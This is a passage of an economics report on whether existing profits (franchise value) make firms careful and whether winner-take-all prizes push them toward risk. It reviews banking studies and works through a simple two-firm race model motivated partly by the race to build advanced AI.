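# Winner-take-all prizes and risk-taking when the profits come from the risky activity

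## How profits can make a firm careful, and what that argument assumes

In a winner-take-all contest, only the competitor who finishes first earns a reward. Elections work this way, patent races come close, and many people describe the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence this way too. Economists have long studied how the size of a reward affects the risks that competitors take, and two branches of economics suggest opposite answers. Research on banking suggests that large profits make a firm careful, because it has to survive to keep earning them. Research on tournaments, where pay depends on rank, suggests that a large reward for finishing first can lead competitors to take more risks. The effect depends in large part on whether the firm already has the profits or still has to win them.

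Two firms could each make the same fortune over the next ten years. One has a profitable business with loyal customers and will make its fortune by keeping that business. The other has no such business and will make its fortune only if it brings a new product to market ahead of several rivals. Both could save time by skipping a round of safety tests, at the same risk of an accident that would close the firm. The owners of the established business would risk their whole fortune for a small saving. For the owners of the racing firm, the shortcut is a way to get the fortune, and an accident would mostly cost them money they did not yet have. The two groups of owners may well choose differently.

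### Rents, prizes and two meanings of risk

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what it takes to keep a firm's resources in their present use. A bakery whose revenue just covers wages, flour and the return its owner could get elsewhere earns no rent, and the owner would lose little by closing it. A firm's existing rents are those it already earns and expects to keep earning if nothing goes wrong. Their present value is the firm's franchise value, which the owners lose if the firm closes. Writers on banking also call it charter value, because a bank needs an official charter to operate.

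Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, trace a bank's franchise value to rules that keep competitors out, greater efficiency than other banks, and long relationships with borrowers whose finances the bank knows better than any other lender does. In the San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024), Simon Kwan and Zinnia Martinez cite an estimate that the ability to collect cheap deposits alone was worth about $1.7 trillion to American banks in 2023.

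The prize in a race is how much more the winner earns than each loser. If the winner earns 100 and each loser earns 20, the prize is 80.

"Risk" can mean either accident risk or variance. Accident risk is the chance that a competitor's conduct causes a failure or a disaster, and the hazard is the rate of that risk over time. Variance is how widely a competitor's performance can spread around its average. In banking the two tend to go together, because a loan portfolio with widely scattered returns may also make the bank fail. Elsewhere, one can rise without the other. A drug company that drops a reliable compound for an untried one raises the variance of its results but may endanger nobody. If it shortens its safety trials instead, it raises accident risk, though the time it gains is fairly predictable.

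### Gambling with other people's losses

Limited liability is the legal rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested. When the company owes more than it has, its creditors bear the shortfall.

Suppose that a bank's owners have put in 5 and its depositors 95, that the bank must return the 95 at the end of the year (ignoring interest), and that it can make one of two loans of 100. The safe loan will certainly bring back 102. The risky loan will bring back 115 or 80 with equal chances, an average of 97.5, so it is the worse loan overall. But the owners do better with it on average. The safe loan leaves them 7, while the risky one leaves them 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 10, which is 3 more. The depositors lose 7.5 on average, because half the time they recover only 80 of their 95.

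Economists call this risk-shifting. *Foreseen Risks* (Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter, 2019) traces the idea to *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which analyzed the costs that arise when a company finances itself with debt and outside shareholders. Ordinary creditors can protect themselves by charging a reckless borrower more. Demsetz and colleagues explain that insured depositors have little reason to do this, because the insurer will repay them whatever the bank does. The losses then fall on the insurance fund, and sometimes on taxpayers.

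Deposit insurance in the United States dates from 1933, but Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, pointed out that widespread insolvency came only in the 1980s, so something had kept most bankers careful for half a century. The illustration can't explain this because it covers only a single year, which implies that insured banks should have gambled as heavily as their supervisors allowed from the day insurance began.

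### The franchise-value argument

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, proposed that the missing element was the charter, since a bank that becomes insolvent may lose it and all the profits it would have brought. He found that owners who take this into account may go to either extreme, avoiding risk or seeking it, and that they become more likely to seek it as the charter loses value. (Gomes and colleagues credit an earlier version of the idea to Robert Merton, in 1978.) Marcus warned that deregulation could lead to more insolvencies by letting in new competitors and so reducing the value of charters. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the same reasoning to explain the timing of the trouble. He hypothesized that growing competition had reduced charter values and that banks responded by choosing riskier assets and holding less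 capital (the owners' own money in the bank), and he tested this on bank data.

Both authors used single-period models and took the charter's value largely as given. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz derived it from future profits in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). In their model, a bank collects deposits each period and chooses between a prudent asset and a gambling asset, which pays more if it succeeds but has a lower average return. At the end of the period, a regulator inspects the books and revokes the franchise of any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full, so a bank whose gamble fails has to close.

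The owners' choice comes down to one inequality. Let *R* be the rent that a careful bank earns each year, and let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of 1 due next year. A bank that is always careful is worth

*V* = *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*).

Now let a gamble add *G* to this year's expected profit and bring a chance *p* of closure. Careful owners have *R* + *δV*. Owners who gamble this year and are careful afterwards have *R* + *G* + (1 − *p*)*δV*. The difference between the two is *G* − *pδV*, so the owners decline the gamble as long as

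*G* < *p* × *δV*.

The no-gambling condition requires the gain from the gamble to be smaller than the chance of closure times the future rents that closure would destroy. Hellmann and colleagues instead compare a bank that gambles in every period with one that never does. The bank that always gambles is worth (*R* + *G*) / (1 − (1 − *p*)*δ*), and requiring that to be less than *V* gives the same inequality.

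In an example with invented numbers, a bank earns rents of 10 a year and its owners have a discount factor of 0.9, so its future rents are worth 90 today. A gamble would add 6 now but bring a 10% chance of closure. The owners decline because the expected loss is 10% of 90, or 9, which is more than the gain of 6. Then new competitors halve the rents to 5 a year. The future rents are now worth 45 and the expected loss is 4.5, so the owners accept the gamble, even though the chance of closure is still 10%.

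Patience matters as much as profit. If the rents stay at 10 but the discount factor falls to 0.8, the future rents are worth 40, the expected loss is 4, and the owners gamble. Hellmann and colleagues show that as the discount factor approaches 1, a bank with any steady profit will refuse the gamble, because one year's gain cannot make up for losing all later profits.

The inequality does not include depositors' losses or any harm to the rest of the economy. Owners who satisfy the condition are protecting themselves, and other people are safer as a by-product. Owners could still choose a gamble that offers them a large gain and carries a small chance of ruin for everyone.

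Banks that compete for deposits offer savers more interest and keep a thinner margin. In the model, strong enough competition brings a prudent bank's margin close to zero, so its franchise is worth almost nothing and its owners prefer to gamble. A bank that plans to gamble also has a reason to outbid its rivals for deposits. At the point where owners are indifferent between the two assets, the gamble must earn them more this year to make up for the risk of closure, so each extra deposit is worth more to a bank that gambles. Hellmann and colleagues proposed a ceiling on deposit rates, which would stop the bidding and protect the rents.

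They also found a problem with the more usual remedy, which is to make owners put in more capital. Owners with more of their own money in the bank have more to lose. But capital is costly to hold, so the requirement lowers every future year's profit and with it the franchise value. If the capital is costly enough and the owners are patient enough, this loss outweighs the extra money at stake, and a stricter requirement makes gambling more attractive.

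In the illustration, the owners' behavior changes abruptly at a rent of about 6.7 a year, so they are careful at 7 but not at 6. Suarez found the same kind of jump in a fuller model and suggested that it might explain why solvency problems appeared so suddenly after years of small changes in regulation and competition. The jump depends partly on how these models are built. Arping (2014), in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?*, let bankers choose their level of prudence by degrees and found that even the direction of the effect becomes uncertain. Thin margins give a bank less to lose, but they also bring it closer to failure, which may make its banker lend more cautiously. Comfortable margins can allow carelessness. Banks with more market power still fail less often in Arping's model, because the cushion of profit matters more than any carelessness it permits. So even where the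 rents are real and a regulator is ready to take them away, more competition can make a firm less willing to take risks and still raise its chance of failing.

### Three premises, and how a race can break them

The franchise-value argument assumes that the rents already exist, that careful conduct keeps them, and that an accident takes them away. Economists built the argument for protected banks under strict regulators, where these assumptions hold fairly well. All three may fail for a firm in a race.

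Demsetz and colleagues describe an imaginary FirstRisk Bank with little capital and little or no franchise value. Its owners lend to a high-tech start-up, knowing that they will profit handsomely if the loans are repaid and lose very little if they are not. The start-up becomes the leader of its industry, and the bank's owners give up risky lending to protect their relationship with a customer who is now valuable. Demsetz and colleagues tell the story for this ending, but it also shows that large profits were a reason to gamble until the owners had something to keep. Future profits that a firm already has belong on the right-hand side of the inequality, where they discourage the gamble. Profits that it can reach only by gambling belong on the left, in *G*, and most of the profits in a race for a new market are of this kind.

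Careful conduct keeps a firm's future rents only if nothing else takes them. Even in banking, this condition holds imperfectly. Gomes and colleagues model banks whose franchise values rise and fall with the economy, and these banks generally take more risk when those values are low. A race adds rivals who may take the whole market while the careful firm is still testing. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, with future rents worth 90, has a 10% chance this year of losing its business to a faster rival if it is careful, while the gamble removes that danger but brings its own 10% chance of closure. The chance of losing the 90 is now the same either way, so the rents no longer count against the gamble, and the gain of 6 decides the choice. If the danger from the rival is 15%, the rents count in favor of the gamble, because gambling is now the better way to keep them, so a rich incumbent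 will not necessarily be cautious.

Whether an accident takes away a firm's rents depends on who responds to it and how. Hellmann and colleagues assume a regulator who detects every insolvent bank and closes it. Suarez also considered a rule that lets the owners of a failed bank put in new money and keep the charter, and governments often rescue banks outright. In a race, closure is a weaker threat if the accident comes after the winner has collected the prize, or if the firm was going to lose anyway and has no rents left to forfeit. The motive for care also weakens when one competitor can cause a disaster that destroys what all of them have, because a firm can then lose its rents however carefully it behaves. Suppose that the bank in the illustration faces an even chance that some rival will cause such a disaster this year. The bank's own caution can protect its future rents only if no rival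 does, so the expected loss from gambling falls from 9 to 4.5. The gain is still 6, so the owners accept the gamble, though their business is as profitable as it was when they refused.

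## Evidence from banks, including profits that come from risk

If the franchise-value argument is right, banks with more valuable franchises should take less risk. This is hard to test because a franchise consists largely of future profits, and banks don't list its value in their accounts. Most researchers have inferred that value from share prices, since investors will pay more for a bank that they expect to earn rents.

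The usual measure of franchise value is Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them. For a bank, researchers add the market value of its shares to the book value of its debts, then divide by the book value of its assets, excluding goodwill (the premium the bank paid for earlier acquisitions). In an example from Demsetz and colleagues, a bank's assets would cost $500 million to replace, and its shares and debts together are worth $520 million. Its q is therefore 1.04, and its franchise value is 4% of its assets.

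### Early tests with share prices

Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 1970 and 1986. He measured risk by the ratio of capital to assets at market value and by the interest rate that a bank had to pay on large certificates of deposit. As he expected, banks with less valuable franchises took more risk.

Demsetz and colleagues used the same ratio for 1986 to 1994, with 938 yearly observations of more than 100 holding companies. They measured risk by how much a bank's weekly share returns varied over a year. This is a measure of variance, not accident risk, but it reflects a bank's loans, debts and other commitments together. When franchise value was higher by 1% of assets, this volatility was about 3.6% lower, so a bank with a franchise worth 5% of its assets was about 18% less volatile than a similar bank with none. Comparing each bank only with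 itself in other years gave a slightly smaller effect, 2.9%. Banks with higher franchise value held more capital and spread their loans over more types of borrower, but they did not lend less or avoid business loans.

Bank managers may be more cautious than the owners because a failure would cost them their jobs. To see whether this affected the link between franchise value and caution, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, added data on who owned the shares of 367 holding companies from 1991 to 1995. The link remained. Among banks whose managers held shares, those with low franchise value took about 50% more risk than those with high franchise value. The exceptions were banks with low franchise value whose managers held no shares, about 4% of the sample, which took less risk than their owners would presumably have liked. Managers at most of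 these banks acquired shares within a year, and risk tended to rise when they did.

The effect may not have been large everywhere. In a paper for the New York Fed, Park and Peristiani estimated the level of risk at which owners gain more from exploiting deposit insurance than they lose by endangering the charter. They found that even in the troubled years from 1986 to 1992, the incentive to gamble was mostly confined to a small fraction of banks. Furlong and Kwan (2005) followed American banks from 1986 to 2003 in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* and found that franchise value restrained risk most clearly in the early years, when it was low on average. The average later rose substantially, but the restraint weakened. They suggested that banks by then had more capital and more watchful creditors, so the fear of losing the franchise made less difference.

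### Why a high share price can mislead

Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011), in *Charter value, Tobin's Q and bank risk during the subprime financial crisis*, doubted that bank charters had become more valuable. Deregulation continued through the 1990s, so competition should have kept reducing charter values, yet Tobin's q rose. They concluded that q could still rank banks by charter value but was a poor measure of how much the charters were worth. In their view, charter values had kept falling while q rose, and the decline contributed to the risk-taking behind the subprime mortgage crisis.

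It helps to take market value apart, as Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, does:

Market value of assets = book value + rents on business in place + value of future opportunities + value of the government guarantee.

Rents on business in place are the extra profits from loans and deposits the bank already has. Future opportunities are the rents it expects from expanding or taking on new business. These two make up the franchise value. The government guarantee is the value of deposit insurance to the bank's owners, which grows with the bank's risk. Tobin's q rises with all three.

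The bank from the previous section, with 5 of its owners' money and 95 of deposits, shows how misleading q can be. If it makes the safe loan, its owners will have 7 at the end of the year, so investors should value the shares at about 7. Adding the 95 of deposits and dividing by assets of 100 gives a q of 1.02. If it makes the risky loan, the owners will have 10 on average, and q is 1.05. The risky loan is worth only 97.5, but the formula counts the deposits at their full 95, even though the depositors or their insurer can expect to lose 7.5. A researcher who relied on q would conclude that the bank had a more valuable franchise when it made the risky loan.

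Similar confusion can arise without any guarantee. Suppose that two banks each have assets with a book value of 500 and a market value of 525. The first gets its extra 25 from loyal depositors who accept low interest. The second gets only 5 that way, and the other 20 comes from investors expecting large gains from a new line of risky trading. Both have a q of 1.05, so they appear to have the same amount to lose. But profits that owners can earn only by gambling do not deter them from gambling, so only the 5 from depositors gives the second bank's owners a reason to hold back.

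Some future opportunities don't depend on taking risks. A bank in a growing town may expect to make many sound mortgages, which it can do without gambling as long as it survives. These prospects discourage risk just as rents on existing business do. Researchers cannot tell from a share price whether investors are paying for opportunities like these or for ones that depend on risk.

Other flaws bias these tests toward supporting the hypothesis. Gan points out that when loans go bad, a bank's share price falls, which lowers q, and its shares also tend to become more volatile. Low q and high measured risk would then appear together even if the owners had not chosen to take more risk. Demsetz and colleagues reduced this problem in their first study by measuring franchise value at the start of each year and risk over the following months, though a bank already in trouble at the start of the year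 could still distort the result.

### A rejection of the hypothesis

De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, found the opposite of Keeley's result in a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023. Higher franchise value, by a standard measure, predicted less capital and a greater risk of insolvency, and he rejects the hypothesis for these banks. De Nicolo' and Zotova, in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, had earlier studied 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. They found that higher q predicted a higher risk of insolvency once q exceeded about 1. Above that level, investors value a bank at more than the cost of its assets, so it seems to have a franchise to lose.

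Some of this may come from the flaw in q. De Nicolò finds that q rises with the rents banks get from government guarantees, and banks with valuable guarantees may well be risky. But q also rises with rents from pricing power, which are the rents Keeley had in mind. De Nicolò also finds that banks with higher rents had higher operating costs, which suggests that such banks become less careful about controlling costs.

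Banks may fear losing a franchise and still not become safer. De Nicolo' and Zotova describe a model in which a bank divides its effort between earning rents and managing risk. Banks in this model become riskier when rents rise or competition declines. This resembles Arping's point about comfortable margins and carelessness, except that here the carelessness outweighs the fear of losing the franchise. De Nicolo' and Zotova also worked through two standard financial models of a bank and found that the hypothesis that this fear makes banks safer would hold only if rents were unrealistically high.

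### Rents traced to their source

Two studies avoid q by measuring rents closer to their source. Gan studied Texas thrifts, savings institutions that specialize in home loans, during the collapse of the state's property market in the 1980s. Oil prices crashed in 1986, a tax reform made property a less attractive investment, and by the end of 1987 house prices in Houston were more than 30% below their 1984 level. The average thrift went from a profit of 0.22% of assets in 1984 to a loss of about the same size in 1986. With the rents on their existing business gone, thrifts had mainly their future prospects to protect. Marcus's model predicts that owners in this position will be very careful if those prospects are good and reckless if the prospects are poor.

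Gan estimated each thrift's franchise value from the part of its pre-crash profits that was predictable from local competition, past earnings and other local conditions. In the cities, profits were lower by roughly 0.7% of assets where a town had two thrifts instead of one. Risk appeared in direct investment in property and in money from deposit brokers, who gather savings from around the country and place them in large bundles, often with institutions that pay high rates.

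Between 1984 and 1987, direct property investment by Texas thrifts rose from 0.96% to 2.28% of assets, and brokered deposits rose from 3.96% to 7.68%. Neither changed much at thrifts elsewhere. The gap between the most and least exposed Texas thrifts also widened, consistent with the prediction of extremes. To find out which thrifts had gambled, Gan scored each one 0 if it reduced its property investments, 1 if it increased them and 2 if it failed. City thrifts whose predicted profits were higher by 1% of assets scored about 0.24 lower. The result for brokered deposits was similar but weaker, and there was no clear relationship among rural thrifts, which seem to have escaped the crash.

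This is good evidence that profits from limited competition made owners more careful, because the thrifts did not cause the crash and Gan measured their profits before it happened. But it comes from a single state, where supervision was weak and the law gave thrifts unusual freedom to invest. Owners elsewhere might have wanted to gamble just as much but had less opportunity.

Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 3,437 American banks from 1996 to 2020 and found that those with more market power over depositors tended to take less risk. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, a bank with loyal depositors can keep most of the increase, so they measured market power by how little of it a bank passed on. On average, a rise of 1 percentage point in the Fed's rate raised a bank's interest costs by about 0.34 points over a year. They measured risk by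 the ratio of assets to capital, counting riskier assets more heavily. A bank whose pass-through was 0.1 points lower (about one standard deviation) had a ratio 7.2% lower, or about 5.6% lower after allowing for size, funding, branches and fee income. In the recession after the 2008 crisis, loan losses were 0.83% of assets at the third of banks with the most market power and 1.33% at the third with the least.

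Banks with loyal depositors might be in places with safer borrowers, so Li and Song compared single-county banks within the same county, and the relationship held. After 2009, when interest rates were close to zero, no bank could pay depositors much less than the market rate, so market power over depositors earned very little. The difference in risk between banks with more and less of that power shrank substantially in those years.

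That shrinkage suggests, though not conclusively, that the rents themselves were making banks careful. Patient owners who expected interest rates to recover would still have had future rents to protect, so they should have stayed cautious. Cautious managers may also attract loyal depositors, and comparing banks within a county cannot rule this out.

### How a profitable business can support a gamble

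Several institutions with excellent businesses suffered large losses in 2008. The Swiss bank UBS's wealth-management business earned more than 30% a year on the capital allocated to it. Over two years, the bank built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against borrowers' defaults, and it lost over $50 billion in 2008. The insurer AIG, one of only three American companies with the highest credit rating, began selling such contracts on mortgage-related securities in 2005 and lost over $100 billion.

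Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, give these examples and consider whether the companies were profitable only because they took risks. They conclude that UBS and AIG were not, because their high profits came from the relatively safe parts of the business. If that is right, these companies took risks even though they had real rents to lose.

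Martynova and colleagues' explanation starts from the size of the gamble. In older models, owners choose how risky a portfolio is but not how large. In theirs, a bank has a safe core business that cannot grow, and it can borrow more to make a side investment of any size that lenders will finance. That investment can be safe or risky. The risky one is worse on average but better for the owners, like the risky loan in the earlier example.

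Let *C* be the core profit, *X* the size of the side investment and *p* the chance that the risky investment fails and closes the bank. Let *m* be the owners' average return on each unit of the risky investment, after paying the new lenders, and *s* their return on each unit of the safe one. (The symbols differ from those in the paper.) Owners who could make either investment at the same size prefer the risky one if

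(*m* − *s*) × *X* > *p* × *C*.

The right-hand side is the expected loss of core profit, much as in the no-gambling condition. This loss doesn't depend on the size of the side investment, *X*, but the gain on the left grows with *X*. Gambling is therefore worthwhile only if *X* exceeds a threshold, *pC* / (*m* − *s*). A more profitable core business raises this threshold, which is the familiar deterrent effect.

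The lenders set a maximum. In the model, owners can abscond with a fraction *b* of the bank's assets, so lenders provide money only while honest business is worth more to the owners than absconding. If the core business has assets of *A*, this requires

(1 − *p*)*C* + *mX* ≥ *b*(*A* + *X*),

which limits *X* to ((1 − *p*)*C* − *bA*) / (*b* − *m*). Core profit raises this maximum too, because owners with a good business have less reason to run off, and lenders will trust them with more.

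Suppose the core business has assets of 100 and the safe investment returns 2%. The risky investment has a 90% chance of returning 10% and otherwise loses everything, so it loses 1% on average. New lenders would recover 90% of their money if the bank failed, and they charge about 1.1% interest to cover their expected loss. That leaves the owners an average return of 8% on the risky investment. The fraction *b* is 18%.

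| | Core profit of 24 | Core profit of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at which the gamble pays | 40 | 50 |
| Maximum size that lenders will finance | 36 | 90 |
| Owners' choice | Safe | Risky |

The less profitable bank would like to gamble on a large scale but cannot borrow enough to make it worthwhile. The more profitable bank can borrow enough, and its owners expect 34.2 from a risky investment of 90, compared with 31.5 from the largest safe investment that lenders would allow. The original creditors, who set their terms before the gamble, lose 5.1 on average.

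Each extra unit of core profit raises the minimum by about 1.7 and the maximum by 9, so borrowing capacity soon outruns the fear of loss. In general, more core profit can tip a bank into gambling only if

(1 − *p*) / (*b* − *m*) > *p* / (*m* − *s*),

and then only when core profit is high enough for the maximum to exceed the minimum, which in this example happens at about 24.5.

This depends on how easily the bank can borrow. If *b* were 22% instead of 18%, lenders would finance at most about 36 for the more profitable bank, well below the 50 it needs, and it would choose the safe investment. The order in which creditors are repaid also matters. If new lenders expected to recover only half their money in a failure, they would charge more, the minimum the bank needs would rise to 150, and the maximum it could borrow would fall to about 64. Martynova and colleagues note that before 2008 much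 new borrowing took the form of repos, short-term loans backed by collateral, whose lenders are among the first to be repaid. The result also depends on the side business being able to grow freely. If its size is fixed, higher core profit only makes the gamble less attractive, as in the older argument.

The result does not require the original creditors to be naive or insured. Martynova and colleagues solve a version in which these creditors foresee the gamble and charge for it in advance, and the result still holds because the bank makes its choice after the interest rate is set. In another version, owners can work to make the core business more profitable or safer, and they may do so partly to gamble on a larger scale elsewhere. Careful management of a firm's main business is therefore poor evidence that the firm will be careful in a new one.

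Martynova and colleagues did not test the model statistically, but it fits some features of the crisis. Losses were often largest at banks that had expanded quickly outside their core business, and banks in advanced economies, where borrowing was easier, got into more trouble than those in developing ones. *Charter value and bank stability before and after the global financial crisis* (2019) found that, among very large banks in OECD countries, higher charter value went with more risk before the crisis and less risk during and after it. The model could explain the pre-crisis pattern, but so could an expectation that governments would rescue the largest banks, which would both raise their share prices and encourage them to take risks.

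### Which rents make a bank careful

The evidence is more consistent when researchers measure the source of the rents. Thrifts with few local competitors and banks with loyal depositors took less risk, and in both cases a careful owner could keep collecting the profits. Studies based on q have found effects in both directions, as expected, because q also rises with government guarantees and with hoped-for gains from risky business. Still, De Nicolò's results for pricing power make it hard to attribute all the conflicting findings to the use of q, and the model of Martynova and colleagues shows how even safe rents can finance a gamble. Existing rents probably make owners more careful about the business that produces them, but they give much less assurance that owners will be careful with a new line of business that can grow quickly on borrowed money.

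Banks also seldom compete for a single prize. Thousands of them earn rents at the same time, and the second-best bank in a town still has its depositors. When Texas thrifts bought property or UBS bought credit derivatives, the gains they hoped for did not depend on being first, and many institutions could make such gains in the same good years. Bank data can therefore show how owners behave when they have more or less to lose, but they include few cases in which a bank stood to make a very large gain by beating all the others, apart from the customers it might pick up when a rival failed.

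## A model with profits to lose and a prize to win

Banks can be in something close to a race. Allen and Gale (2003) point out in *Competition and Financial Stability* that a bank with the largest market share may gain power over prices, so that doubling its share more than doubles its profit. Banks then compete to grow fastest, which gives them a reason to take risks even when they are in no danger of failing. But their owners also have rents to protect, and it isn't obvious whether protecting those rents or winning the prize will matter more to their decisions.

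The small model below, invented for this report, includes both profits to lose and a prize to win. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of any real industry.

### The basic model

Two equal firms each have existing rents worth *V*, and they compete for a prize worth *W*. Each chooses an accident risk *r* between 0 and 1/2, for example by cutting short its tests to save time. If the rival's risk is *r*′, a firm wins the race with probability 1/2 + *r* − *r*′. Equally careful firms therefore have even chances, and a firm that accepts 10 percentage points more accident risk than its rival wins 60% of the time. An accident costs a firm everything, including the prize if it has won, and the loser does not inherit a prize that the winner forfeits. On average, a firm's owners end up with

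(1 − *r*) × [*V* + (1/2 + *r* − *r*′)*W*].

The first factor is the chance of having no accident, and the bracket is what the firm is then worth.

One more point of accident risk adds a point to the chance of winning, which is worth (1 − *r*)*W* because the prize is useful only to a firm that survives. The same point of risk endangers everything in the bracket. The owners do best where the gain and the loss are equal:

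(1 − *r*)*W* = *V* + (1/2 + *r* − *r*′)*W*.

Solving this for *r* gives the firm's best reply to its rival:

*r* = 1/4 + *r*′/2 − *V*/(2*W*).

In equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its own choice alone. Because the firms are equal they choose the same risk, and setting *r*′ equal to *r* gives

*r* = 1/2 − *V*/*W*.

When the prize is smaller than twice the rents, the formula gives a negative number and neither firm takes any risk. The table shows what happens above that level when *V* is 10.

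| Prize | Prize-to-rent ratio | Accident risk of each firm | Average payoff of each firm | Average payoff if neither took any risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.40 | 36 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.49 | 260.1 | 510 |

The risk firms choose depends only on the prize-to-rent ratio, which is the prize divided by the existing rents. Firms with rents of 10 and a prize of 40 choose a risk of 0.25, and so do firms with rents of 20 and a prize of 80. To predict how recklessly firms will pursue a new market forecast to be worth a trillion dollars, one therefore also needs to know what they could lose.

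The no-gambling condition for banks compared an immediate gain with lost future rents. Here the prize affects both the gain and the loss. If a firm and its rival are both taking no risk, a little risk brings the firm a gain proportional to *W* and a loss proportional to *V* + *W*/2, because the firm already has an even chance of the prize and would lose that chance in an accident. This is why risk rises more and more slowly as the prize grows. Once *r* reaches 1/2, a little more risk lowers the firm's expected payoff through reduced survival as much as it raises it through better odds in the race, even if the firm has no rents.

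If *V* is zero, the size of the prize has no effect on how much risk the firms take. The payoff becomes *W*(1 − *r*)(1/2 + *r* − *r*′), so the same choice of *r* maximizes it for any prize, and both firms choose 0.5. Two start-ups with nothing to lose would already be taking as much risk as the race can justify, and a larger prize would not make them take more. A larger prize changes behavior most when firms have substantial rents and the prize is just above the threshold. Raising the prize from 20 to 40 increases their risk by 25 points, while raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 9.

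With a prize of 40, each firm accepts a 0.25 chance of ruin and still has only an even chance of winning. Both would be better off if neither took any risk. But if one firm expected the other to take no risk, it would do best by choosing a risk of 0.125, which would raise its average payoff from 30 to about 30.6. The other firm would reason the same way. Under the best-reply formula, each firm adds 5 percentage points of risk for every 10 its rival adds, until both reach 0.25.

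The waste occurs because shortcuts in this model change only who wins. Allen and Gale describe a different market, in which firms invest to develop a product and the firm with the best product gets every customer. The winner can charge no more than the difference in value between its product and the next best, so its profit equals the value its product adds for customers. Firms can therefore have exactly the right incentive to invest, even though only one of them survives. A large prize can be useful if competing for it produces something better.

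The results also depend on how much cutting corners improves a firm's chance of winning. If each point of accident risk added only three-quarters of a point to that chance, the firms would take no risk for a prize of 40, and the risk would never exceed one-third, however large the prize. At half a point or less, neither firm would take any risk for a prize of any size.

### When an accident leaves the prize alone

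An accident may cost a firm its old business without costing it the prize. It might sell its winning product before the faults come to light, or hold the new business in a separate company that the accident does not touch. The average payoff is then

(1 − *r*)*V* + (1/2 + *r* − *r*′)*W*.

Each percentage point of risk now adds 1% of the prize to the firm's expected gain and only 1% of the rents to its expected loss. With rents of 10 and a prize of 40, the firm gains four times as much as it loses, so it takes the maximum risk of 0.5 whatever its rival does. It would do the same for any prize above 10 and take no risk for any prize below 10. In the basic model, firms took no risk unless the prize was above 20. In a more realistic model, risk would probably rise steeply with the prize instead of jumping from zero to the maximum, since a firm's first shortcuts are likely to save more time than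 its last ones.

Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether the penalty for an accident also applies to the prize. A rule that closed the old business but left the new one untouched would deter a firm with large rents and a modest prize to win, but it would do little to deter firms competing for a prize much larger than what they already had.

A more final penalty does not necessarily make competitors more careful. Allen and Gale discuss two banks that compete for market share over many periods, where risk means larger swings in market share rather than a higher chance of an accident. If a bank whose share falls to zero can later recover, it gambles when its share is low and plays safe when its share is high. If zero is final, the small bank loses its reason to gamble, but the large bank also loses its reason to play safe, and the overall effect is ambiguous. They trace this result to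 the assumption that shares move only a little at a time, so a bank is closed the moment its share reaches zero, before it can pass any losses on to its depositors. That assumption does not fit an accident that ruins a firm all at once.

### When losing the race also costs rents

The loser in the basic model keeps its old business. In many markets it would not, because the winner's product takes the loser's customers. Let losing the race destroy a share *f* of a firm's existing rents. A surviving winner then has *V* + *W* and a surviving loser has (1 − *f*)*V*, so the difference between them is *W* + *fV*. The part of the rents that only a winner can keep has become part of the prize, and the rest is all that a firm can count on if it avoids an accident. Putting these two amounts into the earlier formula gives

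*r* = 1/2 − (1 − *f*)*V* / (*W* + *fV*).

With rents of 10 and a prize of 40, the risk is 0.25 if the loser keeps all its rents, about 0.39 if it loses half of them, and 0.50 if it loses them all.

Kenneth Arrow's work on invention helps to explain the change. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared how much a monopolist and an outside inventor would gain from a discovery that lowers an industry's costs. Let the monopolist's profits be *P* before the discovery and *P*′ afterwards. Its gain is only *P*′ − *P*, because the new profits replace the old ones. A competitive industry has no old profits to replace, and an inventor who licenses a major discovery can collect all of *P*′ in royalties. Economists call this the replacement effect. The inventor earns less from smaller discoveries, since producers will not pay a royalty that exceeds their saving,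 but Arrow showed that the monopolist would gain even less.

The model contains both of Arrow's cases. Suppose a firm and its rival compete to develop a new product worth 50, which would replace the firm's existing business worth 10. If the old business is safe from the rival, winning raises the firm's value from 10 to 50, so the prize is 40. If the rival's victory would wipe out the old business, the firm ends up with either 50 or nothing, so the prize is 50. Arrow's monopolist held back because its profits were safe. Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent, and he wrote that a temporary monopoly that new firms could enter with their own innovations should count as closer to competition.

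He also found that the replacement effect weakens in relative terms as inventions become more important. When *P* is 10, the outsider gains 25% more than the monopolist if *P*′ is 50, but only 1% more if *P*′ is 1,000. A large *P*′ relative to *P* is close to a high prize-to-rent ratio in the model. Existing profits can also discourage innovation in a way that is more like accident risk. *Creative Disruption* (Clement 2008) summarizes research at the Minneapolis Fed on technologies that disrupt production while a firm adopts them. A monopolist earns more than a competitive firm, so it loses more from each disruption.

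Rents do much less to make firms careful when a rival can take them. In a race for a prize of 40, rents of 20 are enough to eliminate risk if losers keep all their rents, but rents of 80 are needed if losers forfeit half. If losers forfeit more than two-thirds, no level of rents is enough, because larger rents give a firm more to lose from coming second as well as from an accident. When losers forfeit 80%, for example, each firm's risk is at least 0.25 however large its rents are.

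In that case, the risk would be exactly 0.25 even if the prize *W* were zero and the winner only kept what it had. Both firms would still gamble, to defend their existing business.

### When one firm's accident affects the other

A shared disaster changes the firms' losses without changing their behavior. If either firm's accident ruins both, each receives a payoff only when neither has an accident:

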